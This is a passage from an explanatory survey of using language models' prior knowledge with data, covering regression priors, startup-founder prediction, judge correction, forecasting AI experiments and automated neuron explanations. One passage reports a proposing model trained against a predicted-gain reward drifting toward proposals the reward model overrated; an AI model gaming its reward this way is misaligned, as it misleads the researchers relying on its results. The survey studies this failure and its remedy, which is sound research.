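where γ is the effective number of coefficients that the data, rather than the prior, determine. In the earlier example with eight uncorrelated features, 20 cases and a noise variance of 1, the squared differences between guesses and plain estimates averaged 0.16. Starting from t² = 0.5, the regression gives the data a weight of 10/11, so γ is 8 × 10/11, or about 7.3. The formula then returns 0.145, and repeating it gives 0.119 and 0.113 before it settles at 0.11, the same value that subtracting the noise gave.

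In the stress test, where knowledge of the features was useless, Claude's original prior raised the error of the predicted probabilities by 0.095 over the standard prior with 20 cases. Estimating t cut this increase to 0.023. The standard prior was close to ideal for this test, and the increase disappeared when the comparison was with a vaguer prior. Estimating t also cut the excess error on air quality, one of the 18 further problems, from 17.5% to 4.3%.

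The drawback was that the error was 0.5% to 2.5% higher on the three data sets where the guesses had helped. Estimating a separate t for each coefficient never significantly improved the results, presumably because 20 cases provide too little information about any one coefficient.

*LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) uses a different kind of prior, which gives each coefficient some probability of being exactly zero. A language model rates the features' importance, and an adjustable parameter controls how strongly the ratings affect those probabilities. A simpler method that relied on the ratings directly did consistently worse than methods without a language model.

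### A gate or a mixture

An analyst could also use the data to accept or reject the whole set of guesses. Zou and Liu tested a gate that first fits a regression with the standard prior. It accepts the guesses if

distance(guesses, fitted coefficients) ≤ distance(zero, fitted coefficients)

and otherwise keeps the standard prior. On repeated versions of the stress test where the guesses were harmful, the gate rejected them 91% of the time.

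The gate failed on the air quality data, where it accepted the guesses in every split. Two features almost determine the outcome there, so the true coefficients are large and even poor guesses are closer to them than zero is. But the gate doesn't account for how narrow the prior is. Most of the harm disappeared when Zou and Liu kept the same guesses but estimated t from the data, so overconfidence was the main problem. The gate can also be too strict. On one of the artificial problems, it rejected the guesses in nearly every split, although they would have cut the standard prior's error by 12.6%.

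A mixture of two priors, one centred on the guesses and one centred on zero, avoids an all-or-nothing decision because both contribute when there is little evidence either way. Their weights depend on how probable the observed outcomes are under each. If both start with equal weight and the outcomes are three times as probable under the first, 75% of the prediction comes from the first and 25% from the second.

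Over the 18 problems and the two duplicates, each with 20 and 50 cases, we can compare each method's error with the lowest error among the standard prior, the model's prior and the mixture. The mixture's error was at most 7.5% above that minimum, while the gate's was up to 13.9% above. This comparison leaves out the zero-centred methods that estimate their shrinkage from the data. On one artificial problem, the mixture was the best of the three, but the published figures imply that it was about 9% worse than one of the omitted methods.

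The mixture is therefore safer than the gate, but the language model's guesses may still add nothing. Zou and Liu recommend asking for guesses only when someone needs to interpret the coefficients and the guesses are probably close. They find that in other cases, shrinking the coefficients towards zero with a strength estimated from the data predicts as well or better. Nearly all the evidence from the 18 problems comes from one small, inexpensive model, so a stronger one might do better.

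### Search with a fixed budget

Prior knowledge and data can also be combined when the data arrive one experiment at a time. *Do Language Models Provide Useful Priors for Autonomous Scientific Search?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, compared four ways of searching for the lowest point of a function, each with the same number of trials. A language model proposing points on its own did better than random search but much worse than the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), a standard optimizer that sorts past trials into good and bad, then proposes points that resemble the good ones. A combination of TPE and the language model had the best average result over five runs, though the results varied a great deal.

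The function was a bowl with its lowest point moved away from the centre. Pretraining gives no clue to where that point is, so the test is little evidence of whether knowing a subject helps. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, used a task where such knowledge could help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 20 trials to find good settings for retraining a neural network that predicts how physical systems, such as flows, change over time. It beat random search in all 36 runs and TPE in 35. Its first proposal, made before it saw any results, was typically better than 92% of random settings.

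DeepSeek also used the scores from past trials, though not necessarily well. Its next proposal changed when Chan and Mora Jimenez reassigned the scores among those trials. By contrast, the models that Gupta and colleagues tested on genes did equally well with shuffled results.

A language model's good first proposal may be little better than a sensible default. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, examined a system in which a language model tunes the settings of small classifiers. The system started at 88.7% accuracy, well ahead of standard optimizers, but that score came from a fixed default it tried before calling the model. The model's own proposals added 0.4 points in cross-validation and nothing on held-out data. Random search starting from the same default caught up within five trials. Chan and Mora Jimenez gave none of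 their methods a default, so a sensible one might have matched much of DeepSeek's head start.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same default settings and 24 hours to tune the training of a small language model. Within a fixed set of 14 settings, TPE and other standard optimizers beat the language models alone. Their combined method, Centaur, runs a standard optimizer throughout, but on 30% of trials a language model receives the optimizer's current estimates and can replace its proposal. The optimizer learns from every result, including those of the language model's proposals.

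With Claude Opus 4.6, Centaur reached an average error of 0.9739, compared with 0.9768 for TPE. With a very small language model, it reached 0.9766. Ferreira and colleagues count the second result as a win too, but its difference from TPE is far smaller than the variation between the three runs of each method.

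## Counting a model's yes-or-no questions equally

Language models are better at guessing the signs of coefficients than their sizes, so one option is to use only the signs. The model writes yes-or-no questions for which "yes" should suggest a good outcome and answers them for each case, and a program counts the yeses. Griffin, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Random Rule Forest (RRF)* to predict which company founders would succeed. They counted a founder as successful if the company was sold or went public at a value above $500 million, or raised more than that from investors.

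Three of the first version's four authors work at Vela, a venture capital firm in San Francisco. One of them, Yigit Ihlamur, is the firm's general partner and chief technology officer, according to *Transforming VC with Gemini API* (Ihlamur, Basu Mallick and Dharmadhikari, 2025). Vela has a commercial interest in showing that such methods can pick startups.

### From founder profiles to votes

The first version, from May 2025, used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for all the language work. One copy read 20 founder profiles, along with notes on what successful founders had in common, and wrote ten questions. A second copy answered them for 20 other founders. The first copy then received each question's score and wrote ten more, and the process repeated until there were 100 questions.

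A filter drops every question whose yes answers pick out successful founders less often than chance. If two questions get nearly the same answers, it keeps only one. A program ranks the remaining questions and shortlists a founder if the answers to at least T of the top N questions are yes.

The labelled founders determine which questions stay, how they rank, and the values of N and T. Every remaining question counts as one vote, as in Dawes's equal weighting, so the founders don't determine any weights. The model sets the signs by wording each question so that "yes" should be favourable. If it gets a sign wrong, the filter discards the question instead of reversing it.

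The best single question in the first version was whether the founder had been involved in a venture capital or private equity firm. Of the founders for whom the answer was yes, 21.8% succeeded, compared with 10% of the whole sample. Questions about marketing jobs, British universities and recent graduation did worse than chance. Griffin and colleagues suspect that many of the failed questions reflected coincidences in the 20 profiles the model had read.

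### A scorecard for two invented founders

In this made-up example, the filter leaves five questions and a founder needs three votes. The learned weights come from a logistic regression on the same answers, with a cut-off of 1.5.

| Question | Learned weight | Ana | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led an earlier startup to a profitable sale? | 1.6 | no | yes |
| Attended a top-50 university? | 0.3 | yes | no |
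| Worked in product management? | 0.4 | yes | no |
| Held a senior job at a large company? | 0.2 | yes | no |
| Worked in venture capital? | 0.5 | no | no |
| **Votes (3 needed)** | | **3** | **1** |
| **Weighted score (1.5 needed)** | | **0.9** | **1.6** |

Ana makes the shortlist if the votes count equally, but Tom replaces her under the learned weights. If an earlier sale matters as much as its learned weight of 1.6 implies, equal votes give too little weight to the most informative answer on the card. But the regression has to estimate that weight, and successful founders are rare. If only four of them in the data had sold a company before, the standard error is about 0.5. The true weight could then plausibly be as low as 0.6, which would put Tom behind Ana.

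### One in ten instead of one in fifty

Accuracy is a poor measure here, because predicting failure for everyone would be right 98% of the time. Griffin and colleagues use F0.5, which combines precision (the share of shortlisted founders who succeed) with recall (the share of successful founders who make the shortlist):

F0.5 = 1.25 · precision · recall / (0.25 · precision + recall)

The measure gives precision more weight than recall because a bad investment costs more than a missed one. A precision of 16% with a recall of 8% scores 0.133, while swapping the two values gives 0.089. Shortlisting every founder would score about 0.025.

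In the revised paper, weighting the answers equally scores 0.097. An elastic net, a regression that shrinks its weights and can set some to zero, scores 0.098 on the same answers, and the best direct judgment scores 0.088. Griffin and colleagues recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the founders (a bootstrap), and the resulting intervals don't separate any of the three methods.

About one in ten shortlisted founders succeeded, compared with one in fifty overall. At that precision, an F0.5 of 0.097 implies a recall of about 9%, so the rule would find only about 14 of the 158 successful founders in the data. Finding one or two fewer would erase its lead over direct judgment. Griffin and colleagues also report runs in which votes scored 0.102 against 0.080 for learned weights, or 0.093 against 0.083, so the gap between these two also depends on details of the analysis.

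The first version reported a precision of 50%, but one in ten of its test founders had succeeded. Going from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by nine. The same evidence would raise a founder's chance of success from 2% to about 16%, so the lower base rate explains most of the drop in precision from 50% to 10%. Some of the early profiles also included press coverage, which would give away the answer if it was published after the company succeeded. Adding 20 questions based on experts' advice raised precision to 54%, but on a shortlist of 30 to 50 names the gain is one or two founders.

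Professional investors appear to do worse. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers, puts the success rate at 1.9% for the market, 3.2% for the startup accelerator Y Combinator and 5.6% for leading venture capital firms. Griffin and colleagues present such figures only as context. Investors can't get into every funding round, and they know things that aren't in a profile. A model trained in the 2020s also has the benefit of hindsight, because its training data covers which kinds of founders did well in the 2010s, even if it can't identify the person in the profile.

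### The missing cut-off

The comparison with direct judgment is not quite fair, because only the votes and the elastic net had cut-offs tuned on labelled founders. For direct judgment, each model had to answer "Successful" or "Unsuccessful", so the results depended on how strict each model was by default.

Models differ enormously in how often they predict success. Chen and colleagues tested nine models on 9,000 anonymised founders, 9% of them successful. The models' precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted success for about half of the founders and GPT-5 for fewer than one in a hundred. Gemini's predictions of success were right 13% of the time and GPT-5's 54%, but GPT-5 found only 4% of the successful founders. GPT-4o had the best F0.5, at 0.251, while GPT-5 scored 0.162. *Startup Success Forecasting Framework (SSFF)* found that models systematically predict too many successes,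 which fits Gemini but not GPT-5. Much of the models' apparent poor judgment may therefore come from a badly placed cut-off between yes and no.

A language model isn't essential for this task. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to the same benchmark's structured fields. The forest scored 0.246 on the public part of the data, about the same as GPT-4o's average.

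### Clinical trials

The second data set contains early-stage (Phase I) clinical trials. Griffin and colleagues built the rules on trials from before 2014 and tested them on later ones, repeating the training ten times.

| Measure | Equal votes | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | .596 | .594 |
| Precision | .572 | .581 |
| Recall | .767 | .716 |
| Share of trials predicted to succeed | .742 | .682 |

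Again the two ways of combining the answers perform about equally well, but neither is very useful. About 55% of the test trials succeeded, so a precision of 57% or 58% hardly improves on the base rate. The averages in the table imply an F0.5 of about 0.60 for both methods, while predicting success for every trial would score 0.61. The AUC shows that the answers contain a little information about which trials are more likely to succeed. If the answers contain so little information, better weights can't add much.

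### Counting the successes

Equal votes should have their largest advantage when there is little data for estimating weights. Griffin and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment that varied the number of successes available for fitting. On both data sets, the advantage of votes in F0.5 was larger when successes were few and levelled off at around 100 successes.

Rare outcomes and small samples usually go together, so they also raised the success rate while keeping the number of successful founders at 158. This did not reproduce the advantage, and above a success rate of about 5% the elastic net was slightly ahead. For a rare outcome, the number of successes is therefore a better guide to whether fitting will work than the number of rows, which is in the thousands for the founder data.

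The advantage appeared only in F0.5. Neither method was consistently better on ranking measures that don't depend on a cut-off. Votes may therefore help mainly by giving a more reliable cut-off when there are few successes.

### Correcting the verdict instead

The opposite remedy keeps the model's direct judgment and uses the labelled cases to correct it. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested this at Amazon on 29 tasks, such as grading summaries, translations and answers to medical questions, with the aim of matching human judges' ratings. For each task, they fitted the correction on 100 labelled examples and tested it on 300, or split the data in the same ratio if there were fewer than 400. They repeated this with ten random splits for each of Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B.

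The correction is a table of weights W, fitted by least squares with a negligible amount of shrinkage. Each case has exactly one model label and one human label, so the solution is simple:

W(a, b) = (cases the model labels a and people label b) / (cases the model labels a)

The corrected label is the b with the largest weight, so the method replaces each of the model's labels with the one people most often gave to the same cases. If a model calls 60 medical queries "non-serious" and a nurse calls 45 of them "not medical", every later "non-serious" becomes "not medical". The correction can fix a consistent misuse of the scale, but it can't separate two cases that the model gave the same label.

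Van den Burg and colleagues report an average improvement in agreement of 142%. This figure averages relative gains, which are very large when the starting point is low. With Claude, agreement rose from 5.6% to 79.9% on types of medical response and from 4.5% to 79.7% on the fluency of summaries. These two tasks account for 103 of the 116.5 percentage points in Claude's average relative gain. Its median gain over all 29 tasks was about 5 points of accuracy, and accuracy fell on four tasks. With only 20 calibration examples, the median gain was about 2 points and accuracy fell on eight tasks.

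Even some of the large gains may have little to do with the models' judgment. After correction, all three models scored between 79.7% and 80.2% on fluency, and between 85.0% and 85.3% on the risk level of medical queries. Their scores would be this close if the correction had changed nearly every label to the most common human one. The study doesn't report the score from always choosing that label. On types of medical response, the corrected scores ranged from 68% to 80%, so the models' own labels still made a difference on that task.

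The same examples helped much less in the prompt. With one example per label, average agreement changed by about 1% for each model. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) likewise found that statistical corrections, including a plain logistic regression, beat raw judgments when human labels were few, while examples in the prompt did poorly. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that rescaling scores was unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated items, and that the judge did better with the rated items in its prompt. Because these results conflict, it is worth comparing both methods on held-out cases.

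More labels eventually stop helping a linear correction, because a straight line can't remove a curved bias. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the correction's accuracy levelled off well before 1,500 examples.

The Amazon correction would not work for founders either. About nine in ten founders with a favourable verdict still fail, so failure is the most common outcome for both verdicts. The correction would therefore change every verdict to "unsuccessful" and shortlist no one. For rare outcomes, the model needs to output a graded score, and the labelled cases can then be used to set the cut-off.

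### Noticing, coding and combining

Predicting from a written profile involves three tasks: noticing which facts might matter, coding whether each one holds for a particular case, and combining them into a prediction.

| Design | Noticing | Coding | Combining | Role of the labelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgment, zero-shot | model | model | model | none |
| Rule Forest | model | model | equal votes | choose the questions and the cut-off |
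| Linear correction | model | model | model | translate the final label |

The results reasonably support letting a model suggest what to look for, provided its suggestions are filtered using labelled cases. The founder questions raised the success rate about fivefold, but the clinical trial questions show that a model can also list many facts that predict very little.

The evidence on how to combine answers is weaker than the design of Rule Forest suggests. Votes and learned weights did about equally well on the same answers, and direct judgment was too close to either to tell which was better, so these results don't show that a model combines facts badly. They do suggest that a model shouldn't set its own cut-off or choose how to use a rating scale. A modest number of labelled cases can fix both problems.

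Coding is the most expensive job to give the model. Answering 50 questions for each of 8,500 founders took about 67 hours when run one after another and cost $21, while zero-shot judgment with GPT-4o mini took 1.3 hours and cost $3. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) points out that answering every question for every case also makes results vary from run to run. *SAJA* (2026) is a newer way to correct model judges that makes one call per case and costs up to 4.8 times less than methods that make one call per question. With this correction, a small open model's scores correlated .70 with the target ratings, compared with .60 for uncorrected GPT-4.1. If the data already have a column for a university's rank or an earlier company sale, a program can check it, and the model only has to answer the questions that require reading.

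## Predicting which AI experiments will work

An AI researcher can often learn within days whether an idea works, far sooner than a venture investor, who may wait years to learn whether a founder succeeds. But each test can take a lot of computing, and language models now propose ideas much faster than anyone can try them. A researcher who could predict the results would know which experiments to run first. The labelled cases in this task are past experiments.

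### Two ideas and a benchmark

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) turned conference papers into test questions. Each question describes a research goal, several benchmarks and two methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The right answer is the method that won on more of the benchmarks. Both methods' results come from the same paper, because different papers may use different experimental settings. A language model extracted the pairs. Students then checked the test pairs against the papers in four rounds, and the error rate fell from 11% to 2.5%. This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing.

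The prediction system first searches for related papers and summarises them. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the outcomes of the 6,000 training pairs, then picks the winner. It was right on 77.0% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 with the same search but no fine-tuning scored 51.9%.

Wen and colleagues asked models about each pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. They describe untuned models as no better than random guessing, but tossing a coin for each answer would score only 25% under this rule. If a coin toss had settled the pairs on which GPT-4.1 contradicted itself, it would have scored between 52% and 76%. Fine-tuning may therefore have raised scores partly by making models more consistent.

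The training pairs helped much less when the model had less prior knowledge of the field. GPT-3.5-turbo, whose training data ends in 2021, improved only from 45.0% to 53.7%. GPT-4.1 reached just 48% when trained on examples of its own written reasoning that had led to the right answer. The successful version was trained on the outcomes alone and wrote down no hypothesis, so it resembles a statistical model that starts from the language model's prior knowledge and is then fitted to the data.

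Twenty-five expert researchers judged 45 pairs on topics in natural language processing (NLP), with five researchers per topic, and spent about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than guessing, while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen in hindsight, gives 60.0%. The system's seven-pair lead over the majority vote could be luck, although the rule about swapping the order applied only to the system.

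### Leaked results and superficial cues

To prevent contamination, Wen and colleagues made sure every test pair had at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cut-off of June 2024, and they limited the search to earlier papers. They left results out of the descriptions. Papers often describe competing methods briefly or unfavourably, so the researchers took the description of each older method from the paper that introduced it.

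The system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had, which suggests it wasn't just picking the newer idea. That shortcut would often work, since papers usually report that their own method won. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea didn't mislead the system much either.

A language model then proposed hundreds of other features that the system might use as shortcuts, of which 289 were testable. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when it had less. Wen and colleagues consider the system robust because accuracy in the harder group stayed at 62% or above for 255 of the 289 features. But the 13-point gap suggests that the system relies somewhat on these features, for example by favouring complex or specialised ideas.

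The best protection against leaks is to use results that nobody has published. An earlier study had paid researchers to carry out 35 new ideas for prompting language models, at an average of 103 hours each. Excluding ties left 33 comparisons between a new idea and its baseline, and the system got 21 right, or 63.6%. With so few comparisons, its long-run accuracy could be between about 47% and 78%. We also don't know how often the baseline won, so always choosing the baseline might have scored just as high.

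### A small model trained on leaderboards

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) showed that a much smaller model can learn a similar task. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public NLP leaderboards and trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. One version learned only from the outcomes. Another also learned to write out its reasoning, through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions. A prediction again counts as correct only if the model picks the right idea in both orders of the pair.

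| Test pairs | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Trained on outcomes | Trained to reason | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP leaderboards | 25.3% | 77.1% | 71.4% | 61.1% |
| Other fields | 12.6% | 45.7% | 49.1% | 46.0% |
| Pairs from Wen and colleagues | 20.1% | 63.4% | 67.5% | – |

The small model beat GPT-5 by 16 points on NLP, but the lead nearly disappeared on 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry. Those pairs are probably harder for any model because they include near-ties, which the NLP set excludes. Most of the lead the small model gained from training seems specific to NLP, although the trained models did far better than the untrained one everywhere.

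The 77.1% also doesn't measure how well the model would predict the results of future research, because Mule and colleagues split the ideas from each leaderboard and period between training and testing. The model could therefore learn which kinds of method did well on a leaderboard in a given year. The third row is a better test of transfer because its pairs come from a separate collection. On those pairs, the small model beat untuned GPT-4.1 but was about ten points behind the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 system.

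The model's written reasoning was not always a good guide to how it decided. One version often wrote that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

### Current models without past results

Newer models predict experiments better without any special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose changes to programs for eight small machine-learning competitions, then ran the changes. Five models, whether or not they had proposed the change, predicted the new score from the code and a description of the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its R² was 0.49, meaning its predictions and the outcomes shared about half their variation. Kimi K3 did worst, at 69% and 0.13.

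These figures may be too optimistic for ordinary research. Half of the proposals were meant to make the score worse, so their outcomes are more varied and easier to tell apart than those of ideas that all look promising.

The predictions of all five models grow more slowly than the actual changes do, so Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes. But even an ideal forecaster would show this pattern, since no forecast can include the unpredictable part of a result. The published figures imply that the actual change tends to be about 0.8 times the prediction for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 times for Kimi K3, so someone using these predictions would do better to shrink them than to enlarge them.

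*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses secret research tasks, so models can't have read about the results. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing at least two earlier results from the same project. The best model's error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the unavoidable error from random variation.

### Putting past experiments in the prompt

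Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how much a large archive of past experiments adds. They collected 2,653 records from nine *research environments*, using 171,862 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Each environment is a fixed starting point with a model, its data, a computing budget and a way of measuring success. They cover pretraining, later training on maths and code, and how fast a finished model runs.

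Each record contains the environment, a change to the starting recipe, and the measured gain or loss. The method puts these records directly into the prompt with a description of the proposed change, and the language model predicts the gain as a number. The model doesn't write down any lessons it draws from the records, so this is few-shot judgment with hundreds of examples rather than a written hypothesis fitted to data.

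The main model was Claude Opus 5. Wang and colleagues compared it with two conventional methods that used the same records. Nearest neighbours predicts the median gain of the most similar past changes, and ridge regression fits weights to features of the changes. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains, which depends only on the order of the gains.

| Environment | Records | Claude, no records | Nearest neighbours | Ridge regression | Claude with records |
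|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on code | 34 | .48 | .29 | .48 | .62 |
| Training on maths | 180 | .43 | .61 | .62 | .70 |
| Pretraining, OLMo3-100M | 320 | .62 | .78 | .67 | .90 |
| Running speed | 457 | .54 | .62 | .72 | .88 |
| Pretraining, diffusion model | 536 | .46 | .49 | .50 | .78 |
| Mean | | .51 | .56 | .60 | .77 |

Giving Claude the records raised its average correlation by .27. If the gains follow a bell curve, Claude would put two random changes in the right order about 79% of the time with the records, up from 68% without them. The conventional methods did slightly better on average than Claude without records, but Claude with records beat both in every environment, so combining prior knowledge with data worked better than using either alone. Some of the records may be close variants of the changes in the test, which would make the task easier. Consistent with this, nearest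 neighbours reached a correlation of .78 on OLMo3-100M.

The records helped more than a better model or more reasoning did. On OLMo3-100M, 13 language models had correlations from −.36 to .62 without the records and from .64 to .90 with them. Raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting added only .04 to its correlation.

### Records from other environments

A new project has no records of its own, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether records from other projects help. For each of five pretraining environments, they gave Claude 244 records from the other four. Its average correlation rose from .63 to .73, and the improvement was statistically clear in three of the five. Two of the environments are different sizes of the same model, so for those two, some of the records came from a closely related environment.

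Nearest neighbours and ridge regression reached .36 and .25 with the same records, well below Claude's .63 without any. For example, changes involving Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, had mostly helped in the other environments, so nearest neighbours predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text). But the Nanochat environment already used Muon, and the new variant made its model worse by 0.036. Without any records, Claude had predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035. Prior knowledge can thus help a model judge whether an old result still applies under distribution shift.

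Better predictions also improved the choice of experiments. When Claude picked three changes out of sixteen, the average shortfall from missing the best one fell by 58% with records from the same environment and by 52% with records from other environments. But the amounts are small: on OLMo3-100M, the shortfall fell from 0.0028 to 0.0007 bits per byte, while repeated runs of the unchanged recipe varied by about 0.005.

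Wang and colleagues then simulated a longer project on OLMo3-100M, using experiments they had already run. In each of eight rounds, sixteen new changes became available, and the model chose three to test and then saw the results. The best gain found was 15.8% higher when the model started with 244 records from the same environment than when it started with none, and 11.6% higher when the 244 records came from other environments. These are averages over only five simulations, which drew on the same 231 candidate changes.

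An archive of past experiments is worth using if it already exists, but collecting one for a single project would take a lot of computing. Each experiment on OLMo3-100M takes about 18 hours of computing, and the 244 records required ten times as much as the 24 experiments they helped to choose. Scoring sixteen candidates takes about 5% as much computing as one typical experiment.

### How many records, and which ones

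In the table, the gain from records was .14 with 34 records and between .27 and .34 with 180 to 536. This suggests that more records help and that most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred. But the environments also differ in how predictable they are, and Wang and colleagues didn't vary the number of records within any one environment.

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of past data on a related task. They asked GPT-5 which of two candidate programs from an AI agent's search would lead to the better result. Accuracy rose as they added more of the agent's earlier programs and scores to the prompt, but small trial runs helped even more. GPT-5 and two other leading models were right 65% to 67% of the time from reading alone, while GPT-5 reached 78.5% when it could run experiments for five minutes first. On a small budget,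 running a pilot experiment may therefore be more useful than collecting more past results.

Records also become less useful when the proposals change. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one language model learned to propose experiments, and its reward was the gain GPT-6 Sol predicted from 100 past records. Early in the proposing model's training, GPT-6 Sol ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly. By the end, it ranked only 37% correctly, which is worse than guessing, because training had favoured proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated.

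The remedy was to periodically run some of the highest-rated proposals and add the real results to the records. With 136 such additions, accuracy was still 61% at the end of training. In one case, GPT-6 Sol had predicted clear gains from a change that did harm. Once the real result was in the records, the share of training proposals for that model family that used the change fell to 8%. With the original records, it had risen from 30% to 79%.

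Lin and colleagues also found less transfer between model families when a model had to invent experiments instead of ranking them. For the Qwen3 family, a small model's proposals produced an average gain of 0.004 bits per byte before it was given any records. The gain rose to 0.031 with 300 records that included 62 from Qwen3, but was 0.003 without the Qwen3 records. The gain from GPT-6 Sol's proposals rose from 0.020 to 0.030 with the Qwen3 records and only to 0.022 without them. Records from other families may be enough to judge a given proposal but not to invent a good one, although the evidence comes from only twelve test situations.

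### Why examples help here

On familiar tasks such as spotting fake reviews, GPT-4o's hypotheses were equally accurate with and without examples. Past experiments probably help more partly because pretraining covers their outcomes less well. A model has read that a lower learning rate can make training more stable, but probably not how it affects a particular small model on a particular budget. The AI studies also supplied more data, which is probably the other reason. They used hundreds of records in the prompt or thousands of pairs for fine-tuning, compared with 30 or 50 labelled examples for the familiar tasks.

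Both reasons are inferences from comparing different studies, and the number of examples can't be the whole explanation. Using 34 records improved the predictions about training on code, while going from 10 to 100 examples didn't improve the hypotheses about jokes or X-rays. The studies also differ in other ways. Experimental records give the size of each effect instead of a yes-or-no label. Claude Opus 5 is much newer than GPT-4o and didn't have to compress what it learned into a written rule.

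Results from the natural sciences fit the idea that added information helps most where a model knows little. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted experimental outcomes with 14% to 26% accuracy, about the same as the 20% for human experts. Background knowledge selected by experts consistently improved the models' predictions, though this kind of information differs from past results.

A more direct test would be to shuffle the gains among the records in the prompt, as Gupta and colleagues did with the gene results. Lin and colleagues came closest to this when they had GPT-6 Sol judge the same proposals with two sets of records. Its accuracy was 46% with the original 100 records and 61% with the updated set.

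## Explaining and auditing AI models from few examples

A researcher can check a forecast about an AI experiment by running the experiment. Safety researchers also form hypotheses that are harder to check, such as what a part of a model responds to, or what habits the model has that its developers didn't intend. Another language model often writes these hypotheses after seeing only a few examples.

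### From a few texts to an explanation

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A *neuron* is a small unit in the model that computes a number, called its *activation*, for every token. If a neuron's activation is high on the names of cities and near zero elsewhere, the model may be using it to keep track of cities. Knowing what each neuron does could help researchers detect dishonesty, for example, but a model has too many neurons for people to study one by one.

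In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated this work. A program first finds the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. GPT-4 reads a few of them, with the activation beside each token, and writes a short explanation. Using only that explanation, GPT-4 then predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some other passages. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

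OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8 but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations after seeing the neurons' activations on them.

One neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now explain *features* instead, which are patterns in a model's activations. They find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few patterns out of many thousands. They explain and score features the same way as neurons. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

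### "Legal language"

In this invented example, a feature activates on the word "shall". Its five strongest texts come from a lease, a will, a statute, a licence and an insurance policy. Given these texts, a model writes the explanation "legal language", which fits all five. The sixth text is "The jury acquitted the defendant after two hours." The explanation predicts a high activation, but the actual activation is zero.

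| Kind of text | Number | Predicted activation | Actual activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, with "shall" | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Random texts | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal, without "shall" | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Not legal, with "shall" | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The explanation has a correlation of 1 on the first two rows. Adding the third row lowers it to .5, and adding the fourth lowers it to zero.

The first five texts all contained "shall", which was already a clue. If half of all legal texts contain the word, five random ones would all contain it only one time in 32. GPT-4o overlooked the same kind of coincidence in the number game.

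A test with few texts will usually miss the mistake. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that Bills and colleagues computed each score from only ten passages, five with the highest activations and five random ones. If 1% of all passages are legal texts without "shall", five random passages will include at least one only about 5% of the time.

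Huang and colleagues therefore tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences. The neurons activated on 64% of these sentences (precision). In a search for other text that activated the neurons, the explanations covered only 50% of the cases (recall). One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

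The recall figure is somewhat harsh because any activation above zero counted, while GPT-4 had written its explanations from strong activations. The same rule makes high precision easier to reach, so the 64% precision is generous. Huang and colleagues also tested whether replacing a neuron's activation with its value on a different input changed the model's answer as the explanation implied, and they found little or no effect. A neuron can therefore respond to a concept even if the model doesn't rely on that neuron when it uses the concept.

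### Near misses and weaker activations

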